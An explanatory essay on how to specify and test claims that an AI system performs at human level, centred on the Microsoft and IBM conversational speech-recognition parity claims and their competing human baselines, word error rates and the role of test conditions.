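# What it should take to certify an AI system as performing at human level

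## What a claim of human-level performance asserts

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser made no more mistakes on recorded telephone conversations than professional transcribers did. "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist.

A statement of this kind is a parity claim, which asserts that a system does a task as well as people do. Developers and journalists have since made parity claims about reading comprehension, questions about images, professional work and intelligence in general, and most of these claims rely on the same method of comparison. A benchmark is a standard task with a rule for scoring it, so that different laboratories can compare their systems. Its test set is the collection of cases on which the systems are scored. Each case has a reference answer, which the scorer treats as correct. For speech, this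 is a transcript that other human listeners prepared earlier, so people supply both the reference answers and the scores the machine is compared with. The human baseline is the measured score of a specified group of people, working under specified conditions, on the same cases as the machine. A parity claim compares the machine's score with this baseline. Both scores measure how closely answers match the reference answers, not how closely the machine's answers match the people's.

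### Word error rate

Microsoft's score was a word error rate (WER), the usual measure in speech recognition. A program lines up the system's transcript with the reference transcript and counts the substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions (a missing word) and the insertions (an extra word). With *S*, *D* and *I* for those counts and *N* for the number of words in the reference transcript,

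$$\text{WER} = \frac{I + D + S}{N}$$

Suppose the speaker said "i was going to call you about the car today" and the system produced "i is going to call about the car today yeah".

| Reference | i | was | going | to | call | you | about | the | car | today | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | i | is | going | to | call | – | about | the | car | today | yeah |
| Error | | S | | | | D | | | | | I |

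That makes three errors against ten reference words, or 30%. These mistakes are typical. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), the paper behind the announcement, reports that the machine and the transcribers each wrote "is" for "was" nine times on the main test. Both also dropped "you" and added "yeah".

The formula weights every word equally, so omitting "you" counts as much as omitting "not". The score also depends on what counts as an error, such as whether "gonna" matches "going to" or whether a transcript may leave out "uh". In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts with their own clean-up rules. They got error rates of 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for the people, roughly a percentage point above the published figures. The gap between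 machine and people did not change, but comparing one team's machine score with the other team's human score would have shown a difference that came from the clean-up rules.

### The blanks in a parity claim

A complete parity claim has this form: *this system* does *these tasks* as well as *these people*, working under *these conditions*, by *this scoring rule*, to within *this margin*. The 2016 paper specifies five of these six elements.

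| Blank | What belongs in it | What the 2016 paper supplies |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact version, with its tools and components | A weighted combination of neural networks, trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech |
| Range of tasks | The cases that the claim covers | English telephone calls between new acquaintances on an assigned topic (the Switchboard test) |
| Reference group | The people whose performance sets the standard | Transcribers at a large commercial vendor |
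| Working conditions | Time, tools, context, instructions | Ordinary weekly production, with one listener transcribing and a second correcting; short segments from one side of the call |
| Scoring rule | The reference answers and the way of counting departures from them | WER under the protocol of NIST, the US standards institute |
| Margin | The largest difference from the human score that still counts as "as good as", fixed in advance | None |

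The machine's error rate was 5.8% and the transcribers' was 5.9% on a test of about 21,000 words, so the machine led by about twenty words. Whether that lead counts as a win, a tie or nothing at all depends on the margin required, which nobody had set.

The system blank has become harder to fill since 2016, because a modern AI product is a model plus instructions, search tools and sometimes other models. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole assembly. They accept the awkward result that the ability a tester attributes to the model then depends on the software around it, much as a person would seem cleverer with a calculator. If a parity claim rests on a test of the assembly, it is a mistake to fill the system blank with "the model."

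Whether an AI model outperforms people can depend solely on the conditions under which the people worked. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI models and 153 people questions about pictures. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so whether most of the models beat people depended on the viewing conditions, which published reports hardly ever give. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

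People and machines are not always tested on the same questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems had passed the human baseline on six of them. On almost all of the tasks, the systems answered the full test set, while people answered only a sample of it. For one task, that sample was 100 questions, 3% of the total.

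Guidelines now call for some of the missing entries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to give the number of participants, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for grading benchmarks, is more lenient. It gives 10 of the 15 points for the relevant item to a benchmark that states a human score without explaining where it came from, which seems generous because nobody can interpret a score without that explanation.

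Specifying the human comparison is feasible, though it costs money. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task. They had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The human baseline is the best attempt on each task. Because *TasteVal* reports these choices, a reader can dispute any of them, for example by pointing out that the best of two or more attempts is a stricter standard than the average expert's performance.

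### How the blanks empty

Stated in full, the 2016 result is that on 20 recorded calls a particular combination of networks made 5.8 errors per hundred words, and a vendor's transcribers, doing their ordinary work, made 5.9. Microsoft's announcement, which gave the machine's rate as 5.9%, said that the technology recognises the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". This generalised from 20 calls to conversation, and from one vendor's transcribers to people. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) generalised further: "Robots are now just as good at transcribing speech as humans." Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity* changed the task, likening the system's accuracy to that of two people understanding each other in conversation, which nobody had measured. People in conversation know what they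 are talking about and can ask each other to repeat things, while the transcribers heard isolated fragments from one side of a call.

These versions could mislead without a false number, because each left part of the claim unspecified and readers assume the most general meaning that fits. The announcement itself supported a narrower reading, since it listed background noise, several people talking, and the full variety of accents and ages as work still to do. The paper was also more careful. It reported a second set of calls, between friends and relatives, on which the error rates of people and machine were both nearly twice as high, and it concluded that no single figure for human performance was appropriate. A year later Microsoft described its achievement as parity with professional human transcribers on the Switchboard task, which specified both the task and the people used for comparison.

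Researchers outside speech also often draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that benchmarks are inherently specific, finite and tied to a context, but researchers use them to support claims about broad abilities such as "language understanding".

### Human-level, expert-level, superhuman and human-like

The usual labels for a good result partly stand for a reference group, and different authors use them for different groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, propose levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of mental tasks that people can. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at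 the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use human-level to mean matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult".

Matching the median adult and matching the median practitioner are much the same standard for everyday skills, but not for specialised ones. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, so a system could match the median adult at that task and still be useless. Matching the median radiologist is a much higher standard. The term "human-level" is therefore best reserved for a system that matches the typical member of a named reference group.

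"Expert-level" can mean matching people who do the task for a living or ranking high among them. Microsoft's recogniser matched professional transcribers, so it is expert-level in the first sense. But those transcribers were doing routine production work, and the comparison doesn't show that the recogniser would rank at the 90th percentile of their profession.

"Superhuman" has the widest range of meanings. On six of the SuperGLUE tasks, it could mean only a score above the majority vote of five paid crowdworkers on 100 questions. Morris and colleagues use it to mean better than every human, and give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins more accurately than the world's top scientists. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that, on virtually any task, would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working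 on a single problem for ten years. The stricter senses are also harder to establish from a sample of people. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile of their human sample to its maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

"Human-like" is measured on a different scale, by which mistakes a system makes. Two systems can have equal scores without sharing a single mistake. Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures how far two systems' results match beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Suppose a person and a machine each answer 90% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes fell independently, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. Error consistency is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points on which their results also match.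 It is 0 if their results match on 82% of the questions, 0.5 at 91%, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same ones. Geirhos and Meding found that the image-recognition networks of the time were very consistent with one another, but their consistency with people was little above chance. Newer models come closer. Kang and colleagues found that models which read the picture and the question together tend to miss the same items as unhurried human viewers, more than their accuracy explains. Even so, each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 items that most of those viewers got wrong.

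Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, found that speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe were also hard for human transcribers (a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard), and that both most often made errors on the same short words. They also showed visitors at a speech-technology conference a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, along with the reference transcript, and asked which was the human's. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), close to chance.

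But the 2016 paper's breakdown shows that the machine and the people made different kinds of errors, even though their totals were equal. The machine substituted 3.3% of the words and deleted 1.8%, while the people substituted 2.6% and deleted 2.7%. Mansfield and colleagues confirmed that the difference is statistically significant. Transcribers tend to leave out a word they are unsure of, where the machine puts down a wrong one. A visitor looking at one utterance at a time could hardly have noticed this tendency. The machine and the transcribers had trouble with the same speech but failed on it differently, which can matter to whoever uses the transcript, since a gap is easier to spot than a plausible wrong word.

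A claim of human-level performance does not require the system to work the way a person does. Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system can do, not how it does it, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that many superhuman systems appear to use methods quite unlike people's. An equal score does not justify inferring that the system will fail where a person would, though users often assume it will.

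### Standards set by people and standards set by the job

All of these labels compare a system with people. Someone deciding whether to use it may instead need to know whether it meets the standard the work requires, which can be lower or higher than what people achieve. A firm that wants to find every recorded call mentioning a certain product could probably manage with transcripts worse than a professional's. A machine that has to hold a conversation may need better ones. Mansfield and colleagues found that transcribers missed 8% of conversational words (such as "um", "uh-huh" and similar cues) in the Switchboard calls and over 13% in the calls between friends and family. Leaving these words out barely harms a written record, but in live talk listeners say "uh-huh" to tell the speaker to carry on, and speakers say "uh" to show they have not finished. People use these signals even when they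 could not write them down accurately. A machine has to recognise them explicitly before it can act on them, so Mansfield and colleagues conclude that human-level conversation may require better-than-human transcription.

A standard set by people also rises when people get better tools. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, since otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and let it do the task. For practical decisions, it is often better to allow current tools. Morris and colleagues point out that the informative comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

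*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes that we stop measuring AI progress against humans, because human intelligence is itself a bundle of specialised skills, and instead measure how quickly a system learns important new tasks. This argument has some force as a guide to research. It helps less when a machine is about to take over work that people now do, because an employer or a patient stands to lose the performance those people currently provide. Even then, the accuracy score may omit something the job needs. Burnell and colleagues give the example of speed, since a self-driving car must identify a hazard both correctly and soon enough to avoid it.

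## The Switchboard claims and the dispute over human error

Microsoft compared its recogniser with its transcribers on calls from an evaluation that NIST ran in 2000. The test set has two halves, each with 20 calls and about 21,000 words. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard half, while friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the CallHome half. CallHome is harder for both people and machines because the speakers are more casual, assume knowledge that an outsider lacks, and sometimes share the telephone with another speaker. Researchers have argued about human error on both halves, but Microsoft's public announcements gave scores only for Switchboard.

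### Where the 4% came from

Until 2016, the usual figure for human error on Switchboard calls was 4%. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) gave this figure in a comparison of people and recognisers on material ranging from spoken digits to telephone conversation. A leading recogniser of the time had an error rate of 43%, so it hardly mattered whether people made four errors per hundred words or six.

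The 4% is the rate at which ordinary transcripts differed from an expert revision of them. Court reporters and temporary employees had typed up the calls. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words of this work. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each conversation, examined the waveform, and voted on passages that were faint, rapid or partly drowned out by the other speaker. Lippmann's source for the result is a 1996 personal communication from A. Martin, so a reader has no document to consult and cannot find out how many people did the transcribing, how much they differed from one another, or how the checkers treated an "uh" or a half-spoken word. The conversations were also not those in the NIST test set, which did not exist yet.

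The figure became a target anyway. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) put human error on Switchboard at "around 4%" and the error of IBM's own recogniser at 8.0%. By then machines were close enough to humans that a point or two could decide which was ahead. The 5.8% that Microsoft reported for its machine would have been clearly worse than a human baseline of 4%.

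### Microsoft's measurement

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Microsoft's researchers called the source of the 4% figure "ephemeral" and measured human error again. The company already sent dozens of hours of recordings to its transcription vendor every week, and one week the researchers added the NIST calls to the batch "without further comment". Nobody told the transcribers that their work would be compared with a machine's, so they had no reason to take more care than usual.

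Hiding the test was a good way to find out what a paying customer gets, because people may work differently when they know a researcher will mark the result, but it was a poor way to find out how well people can do the job. The vendor's two-person routine included no panel of transcribers to compare versions and settle differences. The vendor received the calls as separate clips, as the recogniser did. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the Microsoft system, later conceded that this "deprives humans of a potential advantage over current technology", since a person can use the rest of a conversation to work out an unclear phrase and the 2016 machine could not.

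The transcribers' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. In the first version of the paper, from October 2016, the machine's rates were 5.9% and 11.1%. It made "about a dozen" fewer errors than the transcribers on Switchboard, too small a difference to show after rounding. A revised version gives the machine's rates as 5.8% and 11.0%, the figures later researchers usually quote.

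There was already evidence that the 5.9% figure might reflect the vendor's routine as much as human hearing. The 2016 paper cites a study by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which publishes the recordings. On a later set of telephone calls, transcripts made with extreme care differed from one another by 4.1% to 4.5%, while those made under "quick" guidelines differed by 9.6%. These percentages measure disagreement between annotators, so they are not strictly comparable with an error rate against a reference transcript, but they show that effort alone can more than halve the differences between competent people. Microsoft's researchers thought their own results were in line with this range. They described 5.9% and 11.3% as the error rates of a trained professional in industry-standard production, though the paper's title uses the word "parity" without that qualification.

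### IBM's measurement

IBM's researchers thought 5.9% looked high beside Lippmann's 4%, and commissioned their own measurement, which they published in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (March 2017). The work went to Appen, IBM's preferred transcription company, which knew about the experiment and took an active part in it. Three transcribers worked through the test set independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked each transcript. All four were native speakers of US English whom Appen chose for the quality of their past work, and they studied the LDC transcription guidelines that had been used for the reference transcripts.

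The first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings, and the transcribers listened to everything three or four times. Checking took up to twice the length of the recordings. Since the test set lasts 3.7 hours, each transcriber must have spent roughly 44 to 52 hours on the first pass. Microsoft gave no comparable figure for its vendor.

| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
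| IBM's transcriber 1, before → after checking | 6.1 → 5.6 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before → after checking | 5.3 → 5.1 | 6.9 → 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before → after checking | 5.7 → 5.2 | 8.0 → 7.6 |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's recogniser, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 (revised) | 5.8 | 11.0 |

IBM took transcriber 2's checked error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as its human baseline. Both surprised the researchers, who had expected figures nearer to Lippmann's 4% on Switchboard and much nearer to Microsoft's 11.3% on CallHome. Their own recogniser had just set a Switchboard record of 5.5%, but they reported in the same paper that it had not matched people. They wrote that parity was "attainable" on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They added that Switchboard makes machines look better than they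 are, because most of its speakers also appear in the training data.

As Stolcke and Droppo note, IBM picked the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test itself. This tends to select for luck as well as skill. The three transcribers' checked work averaged 5.3% errors on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. The choice of transcriber matters on Switchboard, where IBM's recogniser made more errors than two of the transcribers but fewer than transcriber 1, even after transcriber 1's work was checked. It doesn't change the result on CallHome, where even the weakest transcriber's unchecked work had an error rate of 8.7%, well below that of either machine.

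The table also shows that the two companies disagree less about Switchboard than their headlines suggest. Microsoft's 5.9% for people lies within the 5.3% to 6.1% range of IBM's unchecked transcribers, so one of IBM's three, picked at random and left unchecked, could easily have matched Microsoft's result. Both human error rates can be correct, 5.9% for a vendor's routine work and 5.1% for the best of three selected people with ample time. Stolcke and Droppo accepted that IBM had made the more thorough attempt to find the limits of human accuracy, but they doubted that it had found them, since one could always add more transcribers or let them confer. They asked where to draw the line on human effort.

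### The gap on CallHome

No such overlap exists on CallHome, where Microsoft's transcribers made 11.3 errors per hundred words and IBM's best transcriber made 6.8. Much of the difference comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. According to the 2016 paper, they omitted 6.5% of the words, which nearly equals the total error rate of IBM's best transcriber.

The omitted words are mostly short. Microsoft's transcribers dropped "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, while the best transcriber in IBM's paper dropped them 20, 18 and 15 times. The ten most frequent omissions in each list total 444 for Microsoft's transcribers and 135 for IBM's best. That difference accounts for about 1.4 of the 4.5 percentage points between the two results, and the lists leave out all the rarer omissions.

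The reason IBM's transcribers caught so many more of them is less certain. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation. A transcriber who has listened to a family for five minutes gets used to how they talk and knows whom they are talking about, which should help more with relatives than with strangers on a set topic. The evidence that IBM's transcribers had the whole call is again a personal communication, from IBM's researchers. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the two companies' results, which are close on Switchboard and far apart on CallHome.

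The omissions may instead have come from haste. A person can recover an unstressed "I" or "and" by replaying the clip, and IBM's transcribers played everything several times. Microsoft's researchers wondered whether the omissions came from "productivity demands", or from a reluctance to write down anything uncertain. Haste would also cause more errors on CallHome than on Switchboard, because casual speech contains more doubtful words to skip. The two companies' experiments differed in context, time, how the transcribers were chosen, their training in the guidelines and whether they knew they were being tested. Neither company repeated its measurement with only one of these changed, so nobody can say how much of the 4.5 points each accounts for.

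Context did not prevent every transcription error. One CallHome conversation contains a name that the reference transcript spells "Bentsy". Microsoft's transcribers, working from clips, wrote "Bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times.

### Microsoft reaches 5.1%

In August 2017 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard. Without naming IBM, it described IBM's result as "a 5.1 human parity word error rate" from a "more involved multi-transcriber process". In effect, Microsoft accepted the stricter human baseline and declared that it had met that one too. The description is slightly misleading, because the 5.1% is the score of one of the three transcribers after a colleague's check, not the score of a transcript pooled from all three.

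*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes behind the improvement. Microsoft's researchers added another type of neural network, enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000, and combined the component networks differently. They also let the system use its own transcript of everything both speakers had said so far when it predicted the next word. IBM's transcribers had been able to draw on the earlier conversation, but Microsoft's had not. In a test of one component, adding this context alone lowered the error rate on the Switchboard calls only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

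The last change lowered the Switchboard error rate from 5.2% to 5.1%, which equalled IBM's human figure. Stolcke and Droppo had noticed that the 2016 system often mistook "uh" for "uh-huh", so Xiong and colleagues added a penalty for writing "uh-huh" and similar words. The error rate on their separate tuning calls stayed at 7.2%. The new system learned the size of the penalty automatically, but the idea came from studying a machine's mistakes on the test calls, and none of the transcribers got to see their mistakes and try again.

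Xiong and colleagues reported no CallHome score and listed CallHome as future work. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) gives an IBM system's error rates as 5.1% on Switchboard and 9.9% on CallHome. Both companies therefore matched the best human transcriber on Switchboard's calls between strangers, but IBM's system remained 3.1 points behind the same transcriber on CallHome's calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's 2016 claim had covered both halves of the test. After IBM's measurement of human error, a better system could make good only the Switchboard half of that claim, and the 2017 announcement was about that half.

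### Whether the errors were alike

Two groups of researchers examined the same Microsoft transcripts from 2016 to see whether the machine and the people made the same kinds of error. Stolcke and Droppo found the machine's output "qualitatively surprisingly similar" to the people's. Four years later, Mansfield and colleagues found systematic differences.

Stolcke and Droppo listed the ten most frequent substitutions, deletions and insertions for the machine and for the human transcribers. The two sets of lists contain mostly the same short words. In the CallHome transcripts, both left out "I" most often, with "and" and "it" soon after. Conference visitors who tried to pick out the human transcript did little better than guessing, but that trial was informal. They could not listen to the recordings because playback failed, and some of the correct answers came from giveaways such as a human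 spelling mistake.

Stolcke and Droppo found one clear exception to the similarity between machine and human errors. The machine wrote "uh-huh", or a similar sound, where the speaker had said "uh" or "um" 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the human transcribers did so four and five times. The sounds are close but serve opposite purposes in conversation, and Stolcke and Droppo suppose that this is why people keep them apart. The 2016 paper offers another explanation, that the quickly made transcripts in the training data mix the two up. The confusion affects only about one word in 500.

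Mansfield and colleagues objected to the lists of frequent errors. Words such as "I", "and" and "the" are so common in English conversation that they will top almost any list of errors, whoever made them. Some entries also rest on as few as four cases. They therefore sorted the words into function words (grammatical words like "the" and "of"), content words (which carry the subject matter) and conversational words (like "um", "uh-huh" and "well"). They then divided the number of errors in each class by the number of times words in that class occur.

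The transcripts look less alike when sorted this way. On CallHome, the machine substituted a wrong word for a content word 80% more often than the human transcribers did, and it inserted content words that nobody had said about three times as often. It missed 65% fewer of the conversational words than they did but misrecognised 81% more. People tended to insert "a" or "the", which made the sentence more grammatical, while the machine's insertions included rarer words, often where it had split a word it did not know, such as writing "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise".

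Human transcribers tend to omit words where the machine substitutes wrong ones, and this difference is larger on CallHome than on Switchboard. On CallHome the machine omitted 3.3% of the words and substituted 6.5%, while the people omitted 6.5% and substituted 4.1%. Mansfield and colleagues think that transcribers may save effort by writing nothing when speech is unclear. They attribute the machine's more even balance to its engineers, who adjust the trade-off between inserting and omitting words to minimize the word error rate. The scoring rule encourages guessing, because when a speaker has certainly said a word, omitting it always counts as one error, while a guess counts as at most one and sometimes none. The transcribers were getting through a week's work, so they had less reason than the engineers to minimize errors under that rule.

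The two studies differ because they address different questions with the same evidence. Stolcke and Droppo asked which words and speakers cause trouble, which a ranking is enough to answer. Mansfield and colleagues asked how often each kind of word goes wrong, and in what way. The difference they describe is already visible in the earlier lists if one compares the counts instead of the rankings. The ten words that people most often omitted from CallHome account for 444 omissions, while the machine's ten account for 248. The later analysis is more useful to anyone who plans to replace a transcriber with a machine, because it predicts what will change in the transcripts. For example, a firm that searches its calls for product names would find more false mentions.

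Mansfield and colleagues conclude that people are generally more likely to miss words than to misrecognise them, but these transcripts support that only for Microsoft's vendor. In IBM's paper, the recogniser's ten most frequent omissions total 290 on CallHome and 160 on Switchboard, compared with 135 and 134 for the best transcriber. The recognisers were different, and ten words are not the whole list, but the comparison makes it doubtful that omitting words is a human trait. More probably, people omit words when they work quickly from fragments. If so, the working conditions that raised the human error rate in Microsoft's experiment also affected the kinds of error that the two studies compared with the machine's.

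An average can also hide high error rates for individual speakers. Stolcke and Droppo found two people in the CallHome calls for whom the machine's error rates were 37.5% and 64.7%, even though its average on the test was slightly better than a professional's. Both shared a telephone with someone who did most of the talking, and the system treated each end of the line as a single speaker. They said so little that their words barely affected the average, but the recogniser would have been close to useless to either of them.

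### Later claims about speech

IBM repeated its human measurement on news broadcasts, with the same vendor and nearly the same procedure. Thomas and colleagues used two test sets, one of about two hours from 6 shows and one of four hours from 12. Three transcribers worked independently, taking 14 to 16 times the length of the recordings, and a fourth checked their work. The transcribers' error rates were 3.6% to 4.4% on the shorter set and 2.8% to 3.6% on the longer. IBM's recogniser had error rates of 6.5% and 5.9%. It made roughly twice as many errors as the best transcriber, and its error rate on both sets was more than two percentage points higher than the worst transcriber's.

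This was two years after Microsoft had declared parity for a second time. The transcribers reported that the news speech was denser than telephone talk, that there was considerable background noise, and that they had to look up many names, although newsreaders mostly articulate well and speak in sentences that resemble written English. They still made fewer errors than IBM's transcribers had made on the telephone calls, while the machine did slightly worse than IBM's best result on Switchboard. Part of the reason is the training data. IBM had about 2,000 hours of telephone speech with human transcripts, but only about 140 hours of news with careful transcripts, and otherwise relied on television captions of uneven quality.

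The machine again omitted more words than the people did. The recogniser dropped 2.2% of the words on both sets, while the best transcriber dropped 0.8% and 0.6%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people can infer a barely audible "the" or "of" from their knowledge of the language. Microsoft's transcribers presumably had the same knowledge, which is another reason to attribute their many omissions to how they were working.

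*Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020; presented at Interspeech 2021) claimed more than parity, reporting an error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard. Its abstract gives the human error rate as "around 5.5%", halfway between Microsoft's 5.9% and IBM's 5.1%. On the Switchboard half of the test, the system made about 107 fewer word errors than a 5.5% rate would produce, but only about 21 fewer than IBM's best transcriber. If "super-human" means better than every person, the comparison with the best transcriber is the more relevant one, though it covers only three people from one company.

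The new achievement was speed, as this recogniser ran only a second behind the speaker, while earlier ones of its type needed to hear a complete utterance before they produced a transcript. None of the human figures comes from people transcribing that quickly. IBM's transcribers spent more than 12 minutes on each minute of speech, and a person typing out a telephone call one second behind the speakers would almost certainly have an error rate far above 5.5%. Nguyen and colleagues may therefore have had a better case for "super-human" than the comparison they made, but to establish it they would have needed to measure how well people transcribe live.

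Meanwhile the Switchboard figures had gained the authority that the 4% once had. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) points out that the public sometimes took 5.1% to 5.9% as the human error rate in general, although the measurements came from one collection of calls. Specialists can make a similar mistake. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reviews the Microsoft experiment and related work, and concludes that human error on read and spontaneous speech "can be as low as 5.8%". But IBM's transcribers had reached 5.1% on Switchboard eight years earlier, and 2.8% on broadcast news.

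## Which people set the standard, and under what conditions

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* reports a 5.5% error rate for IBM's recogniser on the Switchboard calls. Whether the recogniser matched people depends on how one summarises the three transcribers' error rates, because its rate is lower than theirs under some summaries and higher under others.

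| Human standard | Human error rate (%) | IBM's recogniser, at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average transcriber, before checking | 5.7 | ahead by 0.2 |
| Average transcriber, after checking | 5.3 | behind by 0.2 |
| Median transcriber, after checking | 5.2 | behind by 0.3 |
| Best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | behind by 0.4 |
| Weakest transcriber, after checking | 5.6 | ahead by 0.1 |

These differences are small, since 0.2 points is about 43 words in a test of 21,400, but the 2016 parity claim was based on a smaller difference.

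The machine makes fewer errors than the average transcriber working alone, but more than a transcriber whose work a senior colleague has checked. Using the checked figures therefore means comparing the machine with two people. That is not obviously unfair, because the recogniser combined the scores of three neural networks that had each analysed the sound. The closest human equivalent would be a transcript that merged all three transcribers' versions by majority vote on each word. It would probably have contained fewer errors than any of the three, since two people would outvote one person's mistake, but IBM reported no such score.

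IBM picked its best transcriber by score on the test itself, so luck may have lowered the human error rate it reported. A fairer method is to choose the best person on one set of calls and measure their error rate on another. IBM's results allow a rough version of this, because the same people also transcribed the CallHome conversations. Transcriber 2 had the lowest error rate there too, by 0.8 points, so choosing by CallHome score gives the same 5.1% on Switchboard. This is only modest evidence that transcriber 2 was really better, because if the three transcribers were equally good, the same person would still come first on both sets about one time in three.

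A standard set by the best person also gets harder as the group grows. Three people drawn at random from a profession have a 27% chance of including someone from its top tenth (1 − 0.9³), and thirty people have a 96% chance. A machine could therefore beat the best of three and lose to the best of thirty. The average does not tend to rise with group size, but one careless participant can pull it down. The median is less affected by such a participant, so it is a safer summary of a typical person when some participants may not have been trying.

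The right comparison group depends on what the claim is for. A company that sends its calls to whichever transcriber is free will get roughly average work, so the average transcriber is the sensible comparison for deciding whether to replace the service. A claim that machines have passed the limits of human hearing requires a comparison with the best people available, probably working together, and three people from one company are too few.

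### Who takes the test

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for often comparing machines with whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. Large samples can have the same defect. Nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries took part in the original validation of ICAR, a free test of reasoning ability, but about three-quarters of them lived in the United States, most were students, and their average age was 26. UK Biobank, a British health study, gave a short reasoning test to 168,415 of its participants, who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined. A machine that matched the average in one of these samples might not match it in the other, and neither average describes adults in general.

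A representative sample of adults is no help in judging specialised work, which is why tests of dangerous biological skills compare models with trained biologists. Participants also need to know the scoring rules. IBM's transcribers studied guidelines covering hyphens, contractions and half-spoken words. Without that preparation, they could have heard every word correctly and still lost marks for how they wrote it down. A speech recogniser learns many of these conventions from its training transcripts, so an unprepared person is at a disadvantage unrelated to hearing.

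Pay and screening affect how hard people try. Kang and colleagues found that most models answered their picture questions better than hurried viewers did. They paid their online participants $14 an hour and rejected anyone who failed more than two of eight attention checks. In a follow-up with 34 people, they excluded one who had evidently clicked through. That person's median response time was a tenth of a second, and 30% of their answers were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The other 33 averaged about 48%, so including this person would have lowered the human score by about half a percentage point, more than the difference between the averages of IBM's checked and unchecked transcripts.

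Excluding people who did not try is reasonable if the claim is about what people can do, but the inattentive ones arguably belong in the average if it is about what an employer gets from paid workers. A researcher who has already seen the scores could remove weak participants to raise the human average, or keep them to make the machine look better. Researchers can avoid this by setting the exclusion rule before they see any scores.

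### Time, tools and context

Working conditions alone can change a human score by more than the gap between most of the systems researchers compare. Kang and colleagues varied how long people saw a picture and whether they knew the question beforehand. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| People's accuracy (%) | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture as well |
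|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Picture shown for as long as they liked | 75.8 | 81.0 |

Knowing the question in advance raised scores by 5.2 points for people with unlimited time, but by only 1.8 points for people who had a glimpse, since they had no time to search for the relevant detail. The effects of time and context therefore do not simply add, and nobody can correct a published score for one without knowing the other.

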